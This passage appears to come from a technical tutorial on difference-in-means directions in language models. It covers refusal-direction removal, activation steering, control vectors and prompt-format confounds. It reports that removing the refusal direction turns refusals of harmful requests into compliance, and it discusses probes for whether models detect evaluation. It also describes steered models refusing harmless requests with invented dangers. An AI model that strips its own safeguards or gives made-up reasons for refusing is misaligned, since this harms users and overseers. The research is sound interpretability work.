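The phrase search counted 97%, 97% and 98% of the replies as non-refusals. Most, perhaps all, of the remaining matches were errors. One compliant reply matched because it contained the words "cannot be overstated". Leaving layer 12 unedited made no difference, so the removal does not require editing that layer. The researcher concluded that several layers carry refusal redundantly.

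The experiment supports the somewhat weaker conclusion that the signal can be removed at many layers, but it does not show that those layers produce it independently. The residual stream passes from layer 12 straight to layer 13, where the third version removes layer 13's own direction. If the two directions are similar, this edit erases most of the signal that layer 12 passed on, so sparing layer 12 would make little difference even if the signal originated there. To test independence, a researcher would need to remove the signal at only one layer and check whether later layers rebuild it.

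The three versions also differed in ways the reply counts don't show. The researcher computed a score from the model's next-token predictions, with lower values meaning a refusal is less likely. The score averaged −3.67 with layer 12's direction removed everywhere, −0.98 with each layer's own direction removed, and −0.96 with layer 12 spared. Removing layer 12's direction thus suppressed refusal more strongly than removing the layers' own directions did. This is hard to explain if each layer's mean difference is the best description of refusal at that layer.

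### When removal changes nothing

If tool calls continue after the removal, other components may be compensating for the missing direction. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and tracked the logit of the model's preferred next token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more to this logit than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower it, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that had contributed 10 points to the logit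 would then appear to contribute only about 3.

This was an older model, and the researchers removed whole attention layers rather than directions. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found self-repair for many individual attention heads in the later layers of several models, though it was usually incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the name is misleading because it suggests that the model reacts to damage. In their four models, they identified 81 components that could respond to a change in the main true-or-false signal, and 68 of them did so in a predictable, roughly linear way. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which push against the signal even in the intact model. When the signal is removed, they stop opposing it, which looks like compensation. One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2 9B went from lowering the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising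 it by 3.9 as the researchers reversed the signal and pushed it well past its opposite value.

Counterweights may not explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair into reduced suppression by one known type of attention head and increased support from all the remaining components. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, increased support accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With twenty or more removed, it contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression. Some of that extra support could still follow the linear rule that Ahmad and colleagues describe, so the two accounts may overlap. Under either account, the drop in output after removing a component understates its contribution in the ordinary run.

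Backup components are hard to find for the same reason. Earlier researchers identified eight attention heads in GPT-2 small as backups for three primary ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways of ranking heads to find these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the primary heads were removed scored 0.94. Likewise, a direction that seems irrelevant may turn out to matter only when the researcher removes another one with it.

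Either-or scoring can miss a partial effect even without self-repair. Suppose that removing a direction lowers the log-odds of a tool call from 6 to 2. The probability falls only from 99.8% to 88%, so a model that always chooses the most probable token still makes the call, even though the direction contributed two-thirds of the original log-odds. Reporting the log-odds alongside the decision would reveal this effect.

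Removing r̂ at every layer erases whatever later components write back along it, so a null result is easier to interpret than after removal at a single layer. Those components can still compensate by carrying the same information along other directions. Removing r̂ at only one layer deletes fewer unrelated uses of the direction, which makes a positive result easier to interpret, but any later layer can then compensate.

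## Adding the direction and comparing it with control vectors

Activation addition adds a multiple of the difference-in-means vector r to an activation x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average direct-answer activation becomes the average tool-call activation, since (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2). With α = 2, it becomes (5, 3), which overshoots the tool-call average by the distance between the two averages.

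The researcher also has to choose a layer and token positions. Arditi and colleagues used α = 1 and added r at every token position, but only at the layer that r came from. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) edited only the positions after the prompt, so the edit didn't change how the model processed the request.

The same α can change activations slightly at one layer and greatly at another, because typical activation length varies by layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. For example, a vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. The best layer also varied by model in Raj's experiments, lying between 35% and 52% of the way through three models and between 63% and 70% of the way through a fourth, Qwen2.5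 7B.

### Why addition and removal are not mirror images

Addition shifts the component along r̂ by the same amount on every prompt, so it preserves the difference between the two kinds of request. Removal sets the component to the same value on every prompt, which erases that difference along r̂. In the example, the tool-call and direct-answer averages have components of 3.58 and 1.34. Addition raises them to 5.81 and 3.58, while removal sets both to 0.

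The refusal study also applied the two interventions at different layers, removing the direction at every layer but adding it at only one. The removal prevented any component from writing the direction back, whereas after the addition, later layers could amplify the change, counteract it or be unaffected by it.

The exact opposite of adding r is subtracting it at the same layer. Arditi and colleagues also tried this, and in Llama-3 8B, subtracting r and removing it each cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. But subtraction did more damage to the model's behavior on harmless instructions. They measured how well the edited model predicted the unedited model's replies to these instructions, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss was 0.195 without an edit, 0.213 with the direction removed and 0.441 with r subtracted. This is probably because harmless activations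 already have a low component along r, so subtraction moves them to unusual values. In the example, a direct-answer request would move from (1, 1) to (−1, 0).

A vector can also pass the removal and addition tests for different reasons. Suppose r combines a precondition for tool calls, such as a signal that the prompt lists tools, with a separate signal that triggers the call. Removing r could stop the calls by deleting the precondition, while adding r could start them by supplying the trigger on prompts where the precondition already holds. Each result would then depend on a different part of r, so the two together would not prove that one quantity controls the decision.

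### Refusals of harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues added each model's vector while it responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models typically answer such instructions, but they refused them with the vector added. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed three benefits of yoga for physical health when asked, but with the vector it wrote that it could not provide this information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", citing the strain that poses put on the body. When asked for a list of present continuous verbs, it replied that explaining how to generate one would be "illegal and unethical".

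The effect also appears in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer and much smaller model. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, decided before running the experiment that the vector would pass only if it raised refusals of harmless requests by at least 50 percentage points, and by at least 25 points more than a random vector of the same length. Refusals rose from 16% to 84% with the vector, and were 9% with the random one. In a second run with newly sampled prompts, they were 94% with the vector and 19% with the random one.

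The invented danger is the most striking part of the yoga reply. The same request got an ordinary answer without the vector, so the vector caused the refusal, but the reply omits that cause, as the reasoning in the "baby Shark" case did. The stated reason could have arisen in at least two ways. The vector may make the model process any request as though it were harmful, in which case the reply describes the altered internal state fairly accurately. Or the vector may trigger a refusal directly, and the model then supplies a reason because refusals in its training data usually come with one.

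Both accounts predict a reply like the one about yoga. The reply about verbs perhaps fits the second slightly better, since it asserts illegality without naming any harm, but a representation of harm in general could produce the same words. The refusal itself doesn't show which account is right either, because adding a separate harmfulness direction also causes refusal.

These replies show that a model can write a fluent reason, suited to the topic, for an action that had another cause. They don't show that models invent their reasons for ordinary refusals. If a user asks for something dangerous, the danger that the model cites may well be what led to the refusal.

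### Three other explanations of a positive result

If adding r makes a model call a tool, we must rule out other explanations before concluding that r carries the decision to call one.

Any large disturbance might have the same effect as adding the direction, because a disrupted model could fall back on a default action that happens to be the one the researcher was looking for. Raj chose strengths for added vectors that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points, yet accuracy on arithmetic word problems, which this limit did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average. Reversing the vector is an easy check, because a general disturbance should not reverse its effect when the vector changes sign. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3 14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It shifted the log-odds of the intended answer by +4.23, and the reversed vector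 shifted them by −3.90.

The added vector might also do little more than directly raise the probability of certain opening words, such as "I" or "Sorry". Arditi and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding vectors from the last layers. They also found that Llama-3 8B could still write its standard refusal sentence on request after they removed the direction, so the direction does more than control whether the model can produce those words.

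Even so, a change in the odds of the first word may not carry through to the reply. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied language models that accept speech. They measured each model's lean towards refusal as the margin between the raw scores of typical refusal openings and those of typical compliant ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the vector on harmless requests raised this margin by 7.24, while random vectors lowered it by 0.24. Removing the direction lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started from higher margins, which may explain part of the difference.

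Raj found a similar gap for addition. He selected refusal vectors for their effect on a choice between two set answers, then let the models write freely. Another model scored the replies for refusal from 0 to 4, without being told whether a vector had been added. The average was 2.62 without the vector and 2.51 with it, so the vectors did not increase refusal in free text.

Finally, addition might put the model into a state that no prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that it almost always does, including with difference-in-means vectors. Text is made of discrete tokens, so prompts can produce only a scattered set of points in activation space. Under mild assumptions, the probability that a shifted activation lands exactly on one of these points is zero. Even if a researcher designed a vector to hit one, the activations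 would diverge again at the next token.

The theorem applies to a shift of any size, however tiny, so it is less damaging than it sounds. In the example, (3, 2) is only an average, and perhaps no actual request produces it either. The shift is a problem only if later layers respond to the shifted activation differently than they would to a natural one nearby. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models, and the activations of their best candidates remained far from the shifted ones. This is more worrying than the theorem, although a failed search does not prove that no close match exists. The concern about dormant pathways therefore applies to addition as well as removal. Comparing r with other vectors can't resolve this concern, since r might be the only one of them that activates such a pathway.

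### Random vectors and equal disruption

Researchers add a control vector in the same way as r and compare the effects. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as r. If r changes the decision and random vectors do not, the size of the edit alone cannot explain the change.

Outperforming random vectors is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to r. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their real vector and 320 random ones, and found values centered near zero with a standard deviation of 0.014. If r has a larger effect than such vectors, then direction matters, but a vector 60 degrees away from r might work just as well.

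Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without each vector, and adjusted the strength until every vector caused about the same divergence. For a small edit of strength c along a unit vector v,

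KL ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes along each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for a random vector as for the real one, the random vector is added at half the strength.

When the random vectors disrupted the model as much as the real vector did, they shifted the log-odds by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real vector's 4.23. None of the 320 random vectors shifted them as much as the real vector. So in this case general disturbance might account for roughly a quarter of the effect, but not the rest.

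Raj ran the broadest comparison, which covered four models and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and agreeing with the user. For each behaviour, Raj chose strengths that increased or decreased it without reducing benchmark scores by more than a set limit, then fixed them before testing on new prompts. This gave 109 combinations of model, behaviour, direction and strength. On average, they moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4). Random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and random vectors matched on disruption all had average effects close to zero.

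The near-zero averages for random vectors may hide real effects, because Raj's average combines attempts to increase each behaviour with attempts to decrease it. If any disturbance made a model somewhat more likely to refuse, this would count as a gain when the aim was to increase refusal and a loss when the aim was to decrease it, and the two would largely cancel. That may be one reason why Raj found almost no effect from random vectors, while Luo and colleagues, who tested a single behaviour in one direction, found a sizeable one. The comparison still shows that, on average, the real vectors shift behaviour in the intended direction and random ones do not.

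### Shuffled labels

A random vector is unrelated to the prompts, so a stricter control keeps the prompts and the calculation but randomizes the labels. For each pair of prompts, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which one counts as the tool-call request, then averages the differences as before. If the resulting vectors worked as well as r, the effect would come from the prompts or the procedure, not from the contrast between the groups.

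The problem with shuffling is that it can leave much of r intact. Suppose the difference within every pair is exactly (2, 1), and shuffling reverses two of five pairs. The average is then (3 − 2)/5 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2). This vector is much shorter than r but points the same way, so rescaling it to a comparable strength gives r again. If shuffling had reversed three pairs, the result after rescaling would be −r.

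Luo and colleagues found this leakage in their experiment. A quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, so it missed the preset significance threshold (p = 0.016, against a limit of 0.01). This is weak evidence against the real vector, because those four were very similar to it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. Using more prompt pairs would not necessarily help, because it shortens the shuffled average but rescaling restores the length.

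Leakage also makes Raj's result for shuffled labels harder to interpret. A shuffled vector is as likely to point against r as along it, so the average effect of many shuffled vectors could be near zero even if individual vectors had large effects.

Luo and colleagues then pooled their 960 control vectors and grouped them by similarity to the real vector. The table shows some of the groups, all at the same level of disruption.

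| Cosine similarity to the real vector | Average shift in log-odds | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 4.23 | 100% |

Vectors with a similarity of 0.30 to the real one, an angle of about 73 degrees, still had nearly three-quarters of its effect. Success in this experiment is therefore only weak evidence for one particular direction. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. For other decisions, the effect may fall more steeply as the angle grows.

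### Contrasts without the intended difference

Another control applies the same calculation to a different contrast. For refusal, the researcher computes the difference in means between two groups of harmless prompts. Because this vector comes from real activations, it tends to lie along directions in which activations naturally vary, which random vectors mostly miss. If adding this vector does not reproduce the effect, then shifting the model along an arbitrary difference between two sets of prompts is not enough to cause it.

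Foo and Lee ran this control in Qwen2.5-Omni, but removed directions instead of adding them. Removing the harmful-versus-harmless direction at layer 16 lowered the refusal margin by 7.10. Removing directions from eight harmless-versus-harmless contrasts changed it by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, while removing random directions changed it by no more than 0.02. The outcome was ambiguous under the rule they had set in advance, because the harmless contrasts had a clearly larger effect than the random directions.

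The gap between the main effect (7.10) and the largest control (1.89) depends on which harmless prompts went into the main contrast. When Foo and Lee replaced their templated harmless prompts with more natural ones, the main effect fell to 1.79, slightly below the largest control.

Luo and colleagues tested a related control for addition, using random vectors confined to the eight directions along which activations vary most. At equal disruption, 5% of these vectors shifted the log-odds by more than 3.84, compared with 2.35 for the usual unrestricted random vectors. None of the 320 confined vectors reached the real vector's 4.23, but the margin was much narrower, so comparing r only with unrestricted vectors can make its effect look more unusual than it is.

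### A competing target

Even if none of these controls reproduces an effect, the vector could still represent something broader than its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. They used two ethical theories: Kantian deontology, which assesses actions by the rules behind them, and act utilitarianism, which assesses actions by how much welfare they produce.

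For each theory, they subtracted a model's average activation under a neutral instruction from its average under an instruction to apply that theory. They added the resulting vectors while three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave advice on moral dilemmas, and had another model score every reply from 0 to 1 on its use of each theory. The measure of interest is specificity:

specificity = (Kantian score with the Kantian vector) − (Kantian score with the utilitarian vector)

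They computed the same quantity for utilitarianism and averaged the two. Before the test, they set one-twelfth of a point as the smallest useful specificity.

Telling a model in words to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but adding either vector moved both scores in much the same way. In the main experiment, specificity stayed below one-twelfth at every strength in all three models. At the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the paired replies were identical word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical replies differed from what the model wrote with no vector, so both vectors had changed the reply in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched what the model wrote with no vector.

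The part the two vectors share explains this. Any two vectors can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is their average and d is half their difference. Suppose a vector for calling a weather tool is (4, 1) and a vector for calling a calculator is (4, −1), both measured from direct answers. The shared part, s, is (4, 0), which might represent using some tool. The distinguishing part, d, is (0, 1), which makes up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. For the ethical theories, the distinguishing part made up 5% to 8%, and the shared part resembled the vector for an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework.

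Random vectors can't expose this problem because they don't contain the shared part. Both ethical vectors could easily beat them, and a researcher who built only one of them would probably conclude that it represented Kantian reasoning. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone share much less, and at twice their natural length they reached the required specificity in all three models, so the test can be passed. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, although 24 more gave the same result at one strength. In follow-up experiments at other layers and strengths, a few pairs of ethical vectors reached the margin, but their effects were far weaker than those of a written instruction.

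For an either-or decision, a control vector for a competing behavior has to target a third option. For example, a tool-call vector could be compared with a vector for asking the user a clarifying question, using direct answers as the baseline for both. If adding the two vectors separately produced tool calls equally often, the tool-call vector would represent something closer to "do not answer yet" than to "call a tool".

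Changing the prompts can serve a similar purpose. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes, using prompts where the user was wrong and prompts where the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector helped in all four cases when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector promoted disagreement with the user in general. Testing only on prompts where the user was wrong would have made the vector appear to improve truthfulness.

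### When addition works at all

Adding the direction often fails for some prompts even when it works on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2 7B. For about a third of the test prompts, the vector made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

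Two properties of the contrast set predicted how well a vector would work. One is agreement, or how closely the differences within individual pairs align with their average. A difference of (2, 1) points exactly along r, while a difference of (2, −2) has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. The other is separation, or how little the two groups overlap along r. In a longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to one fixed shift being too simple to reproduce behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way.

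Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the result to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖r‖² / (total variance within A + total variance within B)

In the running example, ‖r‖² is 5. If request length spreads the second number evenly between −3 and 3 around its average, the variance in each group is 3 and the ratio is 5/6, or about 0.8. If the spread is only −1 to 1, each variance is 1/3 and the ratio is 7.5. Across models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to the vector. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

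To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known feature direction plus noise. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. So a low ratio probably means r is a poor estimate. If adding r then fails to change a decision, that is weak evidence that the model has no suitable direction. However, the results from real models are only correlations, and they come from multiple-choice questions.

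Shuffled labels leak most when agreement is high. If all pairs differ in the same way, every shuffled vector is close to r or −r once rescaled. The shuffled-label control is therefore least informative for the decisions that respond best to addition.

Agreement and separation can both be high even when the contrast captures something other than the intended concept. For example, both would be high if every tool-call request were longer than its partner by the same amount.

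## Separating the decision from the format of the prompt

Suppose most requests that lead to a tool call are commands, such as "Get the current weather in Paris", while most that the model answers directly are questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The two groups then differ in form as well as in the decision, so the difference-in-means vector combines both differences. Form is a confound here, meaning a property other than the intended one that differs between the groups.

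### How format enters the vector

Assume that decision and format contribute to the activation additively. A request that leads to a tool call adds d to some baseline, and a command adds f. If commands make up a share p of the tool-call requests and a share q of the direct-answer requests, the averages are

mean over A = baseline + d + p f

mean over B = baseline + q f

and the difference between them is

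r = d + (p − q)f

Let d = (1, 0), f = (0, 2), p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Then r = (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 2) = (1, 1.4). Its cosine similarity with the decision direction is only 0.58, and format accounts for two-thirds of its squared length. Collecting more prompts from the same sources doesn't help, because p − q stays at 0.7. The format term is zero if commands are equally common in both groups, whether their share is 10% or 90%.

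Equal shares help less if the contributions are not additive. Suppose the decision contributes d in questions but d + g in commands. With equal shares, r = d + p g, so the vector still depends on p, the share of prompts that are commands.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem, using topic instead of format. For ten concepts, the researchers built one vector from examples with a natural mix of topics and another from examples that were about 90% from one cluster of topics. They used a close variant of the difference in means that subtracts an overall average. With the skewed examples, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so that component had caused the loss. The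 skewed vector still kept more than half of the original score, so a researcher who had only that vector might not have noticed the problem.

### Why causal tests do not remove the confound

In the worked example, suppose the baseline is (0, 0), later layers use only the first number, and the model calls a tool when that number is above 0.5. Adding r = (1, 1.4) raises the first number by 1, as adding d would, so every direct-answer request becomes a tool call. The vector r passes the test even though most of it reflects the prompt's format.

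Removing r gives a mixed result:

| Request | Activation before | Activation after removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that led to a tool call | (1, 2) | (−0.28, 0.20) | Direct answer |
| Question that led to a tool call | (1, 0) | (0.66, −0.47) | Tool call |

Since 90% of the tool-call requests are commands, removing the direction stops 90% of the calls, and a researcher would probably conclude that the direction is necessary. The 10% of calls that remain look like noise unless the researcher reports commands and questions separately.

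Now suppose the researcher groups requests by whether they need fresh information, but the model calls a tool whenever the request is a command, whether or not it needs fresh information. Later layers use only the second number and call a tool when it is above 1. Adding r to a question raises that number from 0 to 1.4 and triggers a call. Removing r from a command that needs fresh information lowers it from 2 to 0.20 and stops the call. The same vector again passes both tests, this time because of its format component.

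An intervention can show how a vector affects the model, but not which difference between the prompts gave the vector that effect. New test prompts from the same sources and random control vectors don't settle this either. A more useful control is the difference in means between commands and questions, with both decisions equally common in each group.

Either-or scoring makes the problem harder to see. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which the prompts for an "age" direction paired young women with old men. Moving along that direction changed the person's gender as well as their age. The change in gender is visible in the pictures, but a score that records only "tool call" or "no tool call" can't show a second change like this.

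### The two sources in the refusal study

Arditi and colleagues print five randomly chosen prompts from each of their harmful and harmless training sets. Four of the harmful prompts are commands to produce something: step-by-step instructions, a video tutorial, a computer virus and a guide. The fifth asks for ideas. The harmless prompts are more varied. Two ask the model to analyse or rewrite a sentence supplied in the prompt, one is a factual question about sleep, one asks for a Memorial Day speech, and one asks for two benefits of going to college.

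So the two sets could differ in ways other than harm, such as length, topic, the kind of output requested, whether the prompt supplies text to work on, and how it ends. Ten prompts are too few to measure these differences. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the study's harmful and harmless prompts with classifiers that had no access to a model's activations. A classifier that used only which words a prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993, and one that used only length reached 0.799. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

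The result for words is weak evidence of a confound, because words like "virus" are part of what makes a request harmful. The result for length is stronger evidence, because a request can be harmful at any length.

Still, this only shows that a confound is possible. Length or phrasing could explain the refusal results only if it made up a substantial part of r and that part affected whether the model refuses. The models normally answer harmless commands, so the command form isn't enough to cause a refusal. But the choice of harmless prompts can matter, as it did in Foo and Lee's speech model, although their result doesn't show which property of the prompts was responsible.

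### A direction that followed the last token

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a specific confound in prompts from these sources. They studied 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, with three random seeds for each of 25 mixtures of training data. All the models received the same safety training. For each run, they computed a "harm direction" as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token of the instruction itself.

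They then projected each test prompt's activation onto this direction and measured how much of the variation between prompts could be explained by the identity of that last token. In 71 of the 75 runs, it explained 97–99%. Two prompts that ended in the same token therefore had almost equal components along the "harm" direction, even if their requests differed.

This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so p − q in the formula is 0.65, close to the worked example. The activation at a token's position carries a lot of information about that token, so the difference in means there would mostly contrast words with other endings, such as punctuation. This can't be the full explanation, because the last token explained only 3–5% of the variation in the other four runs, which used the same instructions. What the direction tracks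 in those runs is unknown.

The refusal direction did better. Chang and colleagues read it at the last post-instruction token, where the instruction's last token still explained 19–57% of the variation along the direction. They then compared models trained on the same data with different seeds, and tested whether models with a larger component along the direction on a given prompt also refused that prompt more often. The correlation was 0.575, and it was 0.580 when they compared only prompts with the same last token. The confound was therefore present, but it did not account for the direction's link to refusals in these small models. Reading activations at fixed template tokens seems to reduce this confound without removing it.

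### Crossing format with context

Researchers have also used linear probes to test whether models represent that they are being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness. The usual contrast set consists of benchmark questions and requests from real users, so the evaluation prompts also look more like exam questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates context from format with a two-by-two design, in which each context appears in each format.

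For the missing combinations, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, and had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice. The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and user requests, matched for length, while the balanced probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1 8B.

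| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output matched the prompt's format in every row. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was detecting the layout rather than formality. These were logistic regression probes, but a difference in means from the same two groups would also include the difference in format.

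The balanced probe's success is less convincing than it looks, because the probe has probably learned to recognise MuTual. It labels 100% of opening dialogue lines "evaluation", though such lines contain little to indicate that the model is being tested, and the design balanced format but not source. The labels are also a problem because a user request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test. If a model represented it as one, the standard probe would be reading that representation correctly. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups are only proxies and that the study covers a single model.

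Sometimes the contrast set makes the two properties impossible to separate. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks for each of three types of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). Each type came from its own benchmark. A probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then predicted each activation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format.

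This conclusion goes too far. Since each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, subtracting what the benchmark predicts is nearly the same as subtracting each group's average, which leaves nothing for a linear classifier to detect. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues note that the step may have removed genuine signal. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was uninformative, because a probe for the benchmark would have scored the same.

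Steering by adding the difference between two groups' averages corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers tested, compared with 31.7% for random vectors (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

### One concept in many wordings

Using identical tasks in both groups removes differences between the tasks, but not differences in the text that creates the contrast. Noël placed each task from a fixed set after a paragraph that described either an evaluation or ordinary use. For example, one evaluation paragraph mentioned supervisors watching the session live, and one ordinary-use paragraph described a private everyday chat. Six wordings of each kind gave 36 pairs, and Noël computed a difference-in-means vector for every pair in each of ten models.

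Vectors from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different pairs of wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27.3% of the variance in the vectors was common to all the wordings. Another 39.9% was specific to the evaluation wording, and 31.5% to the ordinary-use wording.

A similarity of 0.9995 shows that the vector barely depends on the tasks, not that the method has measured the concept precisely. Anything peculiar to the evaluation wording, such as the mention of supervisors, appears in every prompt of one group and none of the other, so p = 1 and q = 0. Adding tasks cannot change that. If we instead average over six wordings on each side, the variance of each wording-specific part shrinks to about a sixth, and the common part makes up about 70% of the total. Even the common part might not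 represent being evaluated, since the evaluation wordings could share something else, such as a stern tone.

The choice of wording can reverse a study's conclusion. Researchers have used such vectors to ask whether larger models distinguish evaluation from ordinary use more clearly. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the vector's score and model size was +0.94 when Noël contrasted the paragraph about supervisors with a description of an agent partway through a live task, and −0.82 when the contrast was the private chat. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends for the 36 pairs were mostly consistent when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items (correlation 0.87).

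Noël did not test whether the vectors steer behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that vectors pointing in quite different directions can still have similar effects, so a modest component that the vectors share might be enough to change a decision. If so, successful steering with one wording would tell us little about the rest of the vector.

### What the prompt alone predicts

A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that predicts the decision from a description of the prompt, without using the model's activations. It is a fairer standard than chance for judging a probe.

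Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used a baseline classifier in a study of conflicting instructions. The system prompt and the user made incompatible demands, such as a reply in JSON (a structured data format) and a reply in plain prose, and the decision was whose instruction the model followed. The classifier's inputs were which of 41 conflicts the prompt contained, which side made which demand, and the style in which each side phrased its demand. For Llama-3.1 8B, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the two outcomes) was 0.80.

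The best activation probe used the covariance-adjusted direction, Σ⁻¹r, and reached 0.97, while the plain difference in means, r, reached 0.81. The score for r is one point higher than that of a classifier that never saw the model's activations, so it is weaker evidence that r tracks the decision than a comparison with chance would suggest.

Even the 17-point advantage of the best probe may be partly due to a weak baseline. The baseline classifier adds up the effects of separate features and cannot use combinations of them. If a model nearly always writes prose, it will seem to obey whichever of the system prompt and the user asks for prose. A classifier has to combine the type of conflict with who made which demand to predict this. A baseline that could do so might score well above 0.80.

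The baseline measures how much of a probe's accuracy a simple description of the prompt could explain. Even a strong baseline doesn't prove that the surface features are irrelevant to the explanation. If a model calls tools because requests are phrased as commands, then the format of the request is the reason for its decision, not a confound.

The test prompts need the same check. Noël found that word counts alone separated evaluation prompts from ordinary-use prompts in a widely used set with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then shuffled the labels in one published method for building evaluation vectors and tested the resulting vectors on this set. Their average scores were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A vector with no intended meaning can therefore appear to detect evaluation on such a test set.

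### Remedies and their limits

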